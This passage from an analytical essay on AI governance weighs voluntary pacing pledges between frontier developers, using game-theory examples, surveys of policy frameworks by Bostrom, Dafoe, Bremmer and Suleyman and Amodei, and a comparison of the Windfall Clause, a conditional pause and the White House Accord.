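Stafford and Trager find a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected until the treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although alliances also help explain this. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, so sharing AI methods could carry a similar risk.

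The main obstacle is that the laggard would have to give up transformative AI for good, which Salib thinks China would refuse to do. The model also includes only two players and their own gains and losses. Still, safety methods would be natural to share first, since they are useful to the laggard and make its accidents less likely.

### What if the rule is wrong?

Developers that commit early know less about what they are regulating. Amodei thinks the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, developers would have used up their pause when it was least useful.

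Opinions can change much faster than that. In September Amodei suggested that governments could pace AI by limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. By November he preferred the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer, as Parekh explains. A developer that had bound itself to a limit on computing power in September would have been stuck with the method he now likes less.

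If signatories can change the rule to remedy this, they can also use that power to escape their commitments. The table compares three compromises.

| Device | How it allows change | How it weakens the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The pledge ends unless the signatories renew it | It may end just when the temptation to race is greatest |
| Review clause | Signatories can amend the rule by an agreed vote | They may vote to weaken a sound rule |
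| Promise about procedure | The rule stays open, but companies must follow set steps before changing it | A company can follow every step and still race |

Whether a pledge ends or continues by default greatly affects its chance of surviving. Suppose five developers have signed, and each has an independent 20% chance of wanting to leave when the pledge comes up for renewal. The pledge has a 33% chance of surviving if renewal must be unanimous, but a 94% chance if it continues unless at least three developers vote to end it. A review clause can therefore be much more credible than an expiry date, even though both let developers reconsider on the same day.

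A review clause is more likely to be worth having when the rule is more likely to be wrong. In the two-player game, suppose a sound rule gives each developer 3, a wrong one gives 0, and having no rule gives 1. If the rule has a 30% chance of being wrong, a fixed pledge is worth 2.1 on average. Suppose a review clause always removes a wrong rule, but developers also use it to escape a sound rule with probability x. The pledge is then worth 2.4 − 1.4x on average, so the clause helps only if x is below about 21%. If the rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, x must be below about 6%.

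Developers could make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by letting a majority strengthen it but requiring all five to agree to weaken it. That would make escaping the rule very unlikely, but if the rule were a mistake, one company that gained from it could keep it in place.

Promises about procedure are safer to make early because they don't depend on getting the science right. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators should be useful whichever danger turns out to matter most. A notice period can also help discourage developers from leaving. If developer A must announce its withdrawal 90 days before speeding up, B has time to prepare to speed up on the same day. A then expects the payoff of 1 for rushing together instead of the 4 for rushing alone, so it does better to stay careful and get 3. This works only if B can detect an early start and 90 days is long enough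 for B to respond.

Developers that expect to learn a lot could sensibly combine a firm promise about procedure with a numerical limit that they can revise. The limit would be the weakest part of the pledge at first, but they could attach a larger forfeit to it as they became more confident that it was right.

### Could developers race to commit?

An early promise is attractive partly because it changes what others do. That gives each party a reason to commit before its rivals, on terms that favour it. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve. If both do this at once, neither can swerve and they crash.

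Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of computing time on a joint safety project, and get nothing if they don't agree. If both wait and negotiate, they get 50 each. But before negotiating, either can bind itself to accept no less than 60.

| | B waits | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A commits to 60** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Both get 0 |

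If A commits first and B finds out in time, B does best to accept 40. If neither knows what the other is doing, both may commit and clash. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 20% of the time, so they clash in 4% of cases and expect 48 each. If they could demand 90 instead of 60, each would commit 80% of the time. They would clash in 64% of cases and expect only 18 each.

Two parties that commit early may clash even if neither is greedy. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AI systems that have each resolved to punish bullies but use different formulas for a fair split. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most that each party could have got.

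Suppose B has only enough staff to use 50 of the 100 units, while A could use all of them. The Nash solution gives 50 to each, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the units two to one, which gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 117 units between them. Each thinks the other is unreasonable, and neither can back down.

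Kokotajlo was mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which could bind themselves by altering their own code, and he wasn't certain the problem would be a big one. Companies are slower and can usually renegotiate, and he accepts that reputational concerns restrain most threats in ordinary life. The problem is probably less severe for AI developers, but making their promises harder to cancel, as supporters of binding pledges want to do, makes it worse.

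Amodei's November plan relies on a government agency with the power to stop a training run, while OpenAI's gives the government no role, as Parekh notes. These are only proposals, so the companies can still combine them. If each company had put billions of dollars in escrow behind its own plan, compromising would be much more expensive.

One remedy is to make early promises provisional. Developers could publish their terms, wait 60 days and confirm them only after seeing everyone else's, although they might then compete to confirm first. They could also agree in advance on what happens if their demands clash. For example, each could receive whatever the other did not demand. If A demanded 67 of 100 units and B demanded 50, A would get 50, B would get 33, and 17 would go to waste. Both would do much better than if they got nothing, and neither could gain by demanding more.

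*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) defends a broader solution for superintelligent AI. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and replaced it with a narrower claim. The narrower claim is that the method could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster, which would still be valuable for companies.

### Who benefits from the pledge?

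The companies best placed to write an early pledge are those already ahead. If every developer pauses for four months, the leader keeps its lead and the others lose time in which they might have caught up. A waiver from competition law could add to the leader's advantage.

Karpf's main complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is that Amodei's September plan trusts the industry to regulate itself. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says and that his proposals could be good ideas. But he argues that they all benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to make rivals adopt tests and audits it already uses. He also argues that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

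Karpf thinks embedded evaluators would be too weak without the government behind them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there. But if evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would come from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal.

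A weak pledge could also delay a strong law. In September, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A pledge could also make the public think the problem had been dealt with. The Straits Times called Anthropic's 14-day wait a "speed limit" in its headline, although only Anthropic had adopted it, as an experiment.

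#### How the companies answer

Amodei says Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when this led people to accuse it of trying to capture its regulators. In his June essay, he conceded that earlier measures were "not enough" but wrote that they "have felt like all that was possible". His September plan called on governments to make rivals admit evaluators too, rather than asking people to rely on Anthropic's word indefinitely.

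Amodei's November proposals answer Karpf more fully. They would let a government agency block a training run inside a company, which would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. He also wants states to remain free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. These requests go against a market leader's interests. But only weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws, so the text it eventually supports will be better evidence than the essay.

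Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do, which is the kind of sacrifice Karpf found missing at Anthropic. But OpenAI's November proposal has no government role or other means of enforcement, so Karpf's main criticism still applies to it.

Amodei also defends voluntary action as a way to change the rest of the industry. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could explain how some good habits spread, but it is less convincing for a long slowdown, because a rival that copied the slowdown would lose far more than it gained in recruits.

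Companies and governments can also build on each other's work. California's law attached a penalty to safety frameworks that developers had first written voluntarily. Legislators can make mistakes too. In Han and colleagues' model, penalizing every unsafe developer lowered the developers' payoffs when the risk was low. A pledge lets lawmakers see how a rule works before they impose it on everyone.

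To stop a pledge from becoming a substitute for law, its signatories could promise not to lobby against a stricter law and to let the pledge end when such a law takes effect. They could also give smaller developers and members of the public seats on the body that sets the limits. If a company refused these terms while asking for public trust, its refusal would support Karpf's argument.

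## What must any system for governing AI development achieve?

Judging a pledge requires a standard, but the people affected by AI want different things. An investor may care most about growth, a government about security and a worker about keeping an income. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposes a way to find goals that all of them have reason to support, without first deciding whose values are right.

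### Asking what should change

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence, general AI that greatly outstrips human thinking, should change what people with different moral and political views want. They start from many such views at once, whereas policy arguments often start from only one. Someone who now gives a goal an emphasis of X should give it an emphasis of f(X), where f represents the change that the special circumstances of superintelligence call for.

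Suppose one person rates economic equality at 8 out of 10 and another rates it at 2, and AI gives both a reason to add 1. They end up at 9 and 3. They still disagree, but both should now want a somewhat more equal policy. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach because it resembles a map with arrows showing which way to move from each point.

The method works only if the arrows follow a pattern. If people of each ideology drew a different lesson from superintelligence, f would just be a lookup table with a separate entry for each ideology. Bostrom and colleagues also leave out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, if AI gave two countries more reason to attack each other, the list would not include "attack more."

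The arrows show which direction to move in, but not how far to go. Superintelligence could give people stronger reasons to want both safety and rapid progress, and the method doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other. Two people who accept the whole list could still disagree about whether a developer should wait 14 days or 90.

### Twelve goals in four groups

| Group | Goal | Why superintelligence makes it more important |
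|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Expeditious progress | The possible gains in wealth, health and lifespan are enormous |
| | AI safety | The risk of destruction, including human extinction, may not be small |
| | Conditional stabilisation, or drastic action if nothing less would prevent a catastrophe | New inventions could make it cheap to destroy humanity, and racing developers may neglect safety |
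| | Non-turbulence | Rapid change can break old agreements and outpace lawmakers |
| **Allocation** | Universal benefit | Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it |
| | Epsilon-magnanimity, or at least a tiny share for widely acceptable causes | When wealth is vast, a tiny share can achieve a great deal |
| | Continuity | Wealth and power could concentrate or change hands abruptly |
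| **Population** | Preventing "mind crime", the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer | Developers could create huge numbers of such minds cheaply and out of sight |
| | Population policy | Digital minds could multiply fast enough to cause mass poverty or swamp elections |
| **Process** | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Familiar assumptions may stop applying |
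| | Speed and decisiveness | Events may move faster than treaties |
| | Adaptability | Some norms may no longer do their job |

Rapid progress is a goal that supporters of a slowdown can easily forget, but even a worthwhile delay can lead to deaths. If superintelligence led to treatments for ageing, some people alive today would survive only if it arrived in time. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

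Conditional stabilisation is the most troubling item. It might require intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous research, or a "singleton", a world order with a single authority at the top. Bostrom and colleagues want such measures to be available if they are the only way to avert a catastrophe.

The case for universal benefit rests on fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a disaster, so she should share the gains if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest more broadly that policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk. Such compensation matters most when nobody could compensate them after a disaster, because they would be dead or the company responsible couldn't pay.

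Epsilon-magnanimity is named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. Giving 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion. That would be 5% of the world economy if the economy were about 75 times its 2017 size, which would take roughly six doublings. In a world that rich, it might matter little whether the wealthiest gave away 1% or 10%, as long as they gave something.

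Most people would also rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Since nobody knows who will end up in charge, Bostrom and colleagues conclude that most people have reason to want power, as well as money, to be spread widely.

The population goals are the furthest from anything developers have promised. If digital minds had one vote each, anyone who could afford enough copies could buy an election. To prevent this, a society would have to deny some of these minds an equal vote or limit copying.

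The process goals relate more directly to pacing. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able either to decide quickly or to slow AI development enough for slower decisions to work. They also warn that AI could become so persuasive that a person's consent no longer shows that a deal is fair. Adaptability would let society change the rules on consent, for example by requiring that the person have their own AI adviser.

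### When can rivals stop racing?

Rivals can share all these goals and still race. In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) therefore asks how countries might avoid or end a race. Possible solutions range from unwritten norms to agreements, treaties and permanent institutions. Norms can arise without a formal agreement, but they tend to be crude. Institutions can check compliance and settle unclear cases, but creating them takes more cooperation.

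Dafoe suggests six conditions that make cooperation more likely. They also fit companies fairly well.

| Condition | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 | The situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Could be favourable, if they come to fear an unrestricted race | Leaders of several American developers support pacing |
| They otherwise trust each other | Fairly favourable between China and the West | Mixed, with chip controls but also moves towards a hotline |
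| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable | No agreed measure of a slowdown |
| Checks are easy, public and fast | Unfavourable, though technology might help | Evaluators have begun work, but companies control their access |
| Being cheated carries little risk | Unfavourable, though technology might help | A lead of a few months could prove decisive |
| There is little incentive to cheat | Unfavourable | Anthropic calls the incentive "enormous" |

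The first condition has improved the most, because executives now say publicly that racing is dangerous. Developers should find it easier to agree on a measure than to remove the incentive to cheat, since agreeing on one wouldn't require them to give up any of their lead.

Dafoe also describes four kinds of outside body, in order of increasing power. A safety agency would set standards. A body like the World Trade Organization would also rule on breaches and authorise countries to impose sanctions. A stronger one could enforce its own rulings, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology itself. METR and the other embedded evaluators already do some of the checking, but without the common standards that a safety agency would set.

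The agenda also argues directly for early commitments. Dafoe thinks it may be possible to agree now on redistributing the wealth that AI creates, because people care less about distant money than about money today, each extra dollar matters less to the very rich, and nobody knows who will own that wealth. The Windfall Clause rests on much the same reasoning.

### Principles for governments

Political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman offer five principles for policymakers in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023).

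- **Precautionary.** The possible harms are catastrophic, so rules should guard against them in advance.
- **Agile.** AI changes quickly, so rules must be able to change and correct themselves.
- **Inclusive.** Private companies control the technology, so governments should work with them and make them parties to international agreements.
- **Impermeable.** One defector could release a dangerous model that others then copy, so an agreement should be easy to join and costly to leave.
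- **Targeted.** Different risks need different tools.

Amodei's November essay is closer to a draft law. It proposes five elements, which Parekh describes in more detail.

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed testers look for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run.
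3. **Embedded evaluators.** They check that safety practices work as described.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers wait before using a new model to improve its successors. Even a short wait stops a model from starting on the next generation at once, Amodei argued, according to Reuters.
5. **Pacing.** An agency holds back models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Parekh points out that testing and pacing together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent. Anthropic's leaked October draft would have given the government much less power.

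The plan rests on Amodei's belief that good engineering and the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is wrong, a developer could satisfy all five elements and still cause a disaster. In that case only a halt would be safe, at least until someone found a better way to control AI.

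### Six requirements

Six requirements cover most of what these lists have to say about a pledge between developers.

| Requirement | Bostrom and colleagues | Dafoe | Bremmer and Suleyman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduces risk** | AI safety, conditional stabilisation | Security | Precaution | Speed limit, pacing |
| **Can be verified** | Not a separate goal | Easy, public and fast checks | Watertight compliance | Assessments, audits and evaluators |
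| **Survives defection** | Conditional stabilisation | Little risk from being cheated, little incentive to cheat | Impermeability | Power to block training |
| **Adapts** | Adaptability | Principles that "learn with us" | Agility | Not a separate element |
| **Includes those affected** | Discussed, but not a separate goal | Learn what different groups want, and assure the public that the system is well run | Companies, but not the wider public | Not among the five |
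| **Shares benefits** | Universal benefit, epsilon-magnanimity | Early commitments to redistribute wealth | Not among the five | Not among the five |

All four sources treat safety as a central concern, but they offer much less support for including the people affected in decisions. Bostrom and colleagues discuss political participation mainly as a norm that superintelligence might undermine, and suggest that people may need to rethink the reasons for it. Their argument about fairness is still one reason to make inclusion a requirement. If people deserve compensation for a risk that others impose on them, they also have a strong claim to a say in how large that risk is.

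Amodei has separately proposed ways to share benefits. In June, Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The short list leaves out digital minds because a pledge about pace can do little for them except give more time. It also leaves out expeditious progress, which would count against every pause. A permanent ban could therefore score well on these six requirements while depriving people of cures, so anyone using the list should count lost benefits as a drawback.

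### Where the requirements conflict

Consultation takes time. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months, and agreeing on a rule takes eight months because many groups have a say. The rule is two generations out of date when it takes effect. If each developer had to wait another 90 days between generations, a generation would last about seven months, and the rule would be only slightly more than one generation out of date. Pacing development can therefore give more groups time to take part, as long as a smaller group can first impose the wait.

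People also disagree about who should take part in governing AI. Bremmer and Suleyman want companies to take part because they think governments can't oversee AI without them. Karpf worries that the industry already has too much power over its own rules. A system could address both concerns by letting companies supply evidence and technical advice while others make the final decision.

Bremmer and Suleyman want an agreement that is hard to leave and easy to change. An agreement can be both if signatories can tighten the rules by vote, as they can under the Montreal Protocol, and would lose a lot by leaving. But the more freely a majority can change the rules, the less a developer knows about what it is signing, and the more reason it has to stay out.

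Dafoe identifies a conflict between security and autonomy. Stopping every dangerous project might require extensive surveillance or central control, and the same powers could help a government become totalitarian. He asks which arrangements would keep the world safe while infringing least on freedom. Inspecting large data centres is much less intrusive than monitoring every programmer, but it may not be enough if dangerous models become cheap to train.

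### Three commitments put to the test

The table assesses the Windfall Clause with its illustrative brackets, the White House Accord as signed, and a strong version of a conditional pause. In this version, every leading American developer has agreed to stop when any of them fails a shared test, and a developer that continues pays a forfeit.

| Requirement | Windfall Clause | Conditional pause | White House Accord |
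|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduces risk** | Hardly | Yes, if developers use the time for safety work | Possibly, by exposing faults, but nobody has to slow down |
| **Can be verified** | Mostly, from company accounts | Partly, since large training runs are easier to spot than research | Partly, but companies choose their own auditors |
| **Survives defection** | Fairly well, unless the winner can defy the courts | Only if the forfeit is large and outsiders are well behind | No, because a breach carries no penalty |
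| **Adapts** | Payments rise with profits, but the terms are hard to change | Yes, if signatories can revise the test | Yes, but companies can set weak standards |
| **Includes those affected** | They may receive money but have no vote | No, unless the signatories give them seats | The US president took part, but most people affected live elsewhere |
| **Shares benefits** | Yes | No | No |

The Windfall Clause does best on benefits. A company with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe 0.209% of gross world product. Divided equally among everyone alive, that would have been about $22 each in 2017, but about $1,700 in an economy 75 times as large. If the company's profits reached about 16% of gross world product, its donation could pay for the entire $40,000 income. With profits of 2%, though, the clause would barely make the race safer in Bova and colleagues' model.

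The conditional pause could reduce risk the most, but only if developers comply. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points if every developer complied, and by nothing otherwise. If there is a 40% chance that they all comply, the pause lowers the risk by 4 points on average. The benefit could be smaller still if a breach put the least careful developer in the lead. A pause that meets five of the requirements but fails when one developer breaks it may therefore reduce risk very little.

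The accord asks the least of its signatories. Basu summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Newsweek's commentary, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), mocked the idea of a "morally binding" agreement by saying that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. Reputation restrains companies to some extent, but under the accord they have little to be embarrassed about if they keep racing.

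Developers could sign both a windfall clause and a conditional pause. Each would make up for some of the other's weaknesses, but neither would give the public a vote.

### What companies can't do without government

Companies can bind themselves, let evaluators in, and revise their own tests and give away their profits, but they can't bind a developer that refuses to sign or inspect its data centres. The best they can do is make signing more attractive or threaten to speed up again. A pledge can therefore withstand developers that ignore it only while they are too far behind to matter.

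National law could bind every developer within a country's reach. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington was already considering giving the accord legal force when the companies signed it. Legal force could add the penalty the accord lacks without doing much more to reduce risk. Amodei's proposed power to block training would go further.

Covering foreign developers would require an agreement between governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting large training runs and dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Verification is central to their plan because the two governments don't trust each other. A pledge between companies could test some of the verification methods, but it couldn't give inspectors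 the right to enter a Chinese data centre.

Companies also can't make their own decisions legitimate. They could give members of the public a role in their decisions, but they would still choose who took part and could withdraw that role. An elected government answers to its voters, but someone in Azerbaijan would bear the risk of American AI without a vote in American elections. Including everyone affected would require international institutions, which take the longest to build.

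Companies can only partly ensure that benefits are shared, because a windfall clause doesn't bind a winner that never signed it. A government can tax any company within its jurisdiction. Liability law can make a careless company pay for harm, but it works poorly for the worst disasters, which might kill the victims and bankrupt the company. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation in addition to liability.

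Government power brings risks too. Dafoe warns that an institution strong enough to control AI could be hijacked, and lists fair elections, independent courts and limits on state power among the protections countries have used against tyranny. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined procedure, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. An international agency with the power to stop a training run would need similar limits, and its member governments would have to agree on them before they knew whose training run it would stop first.
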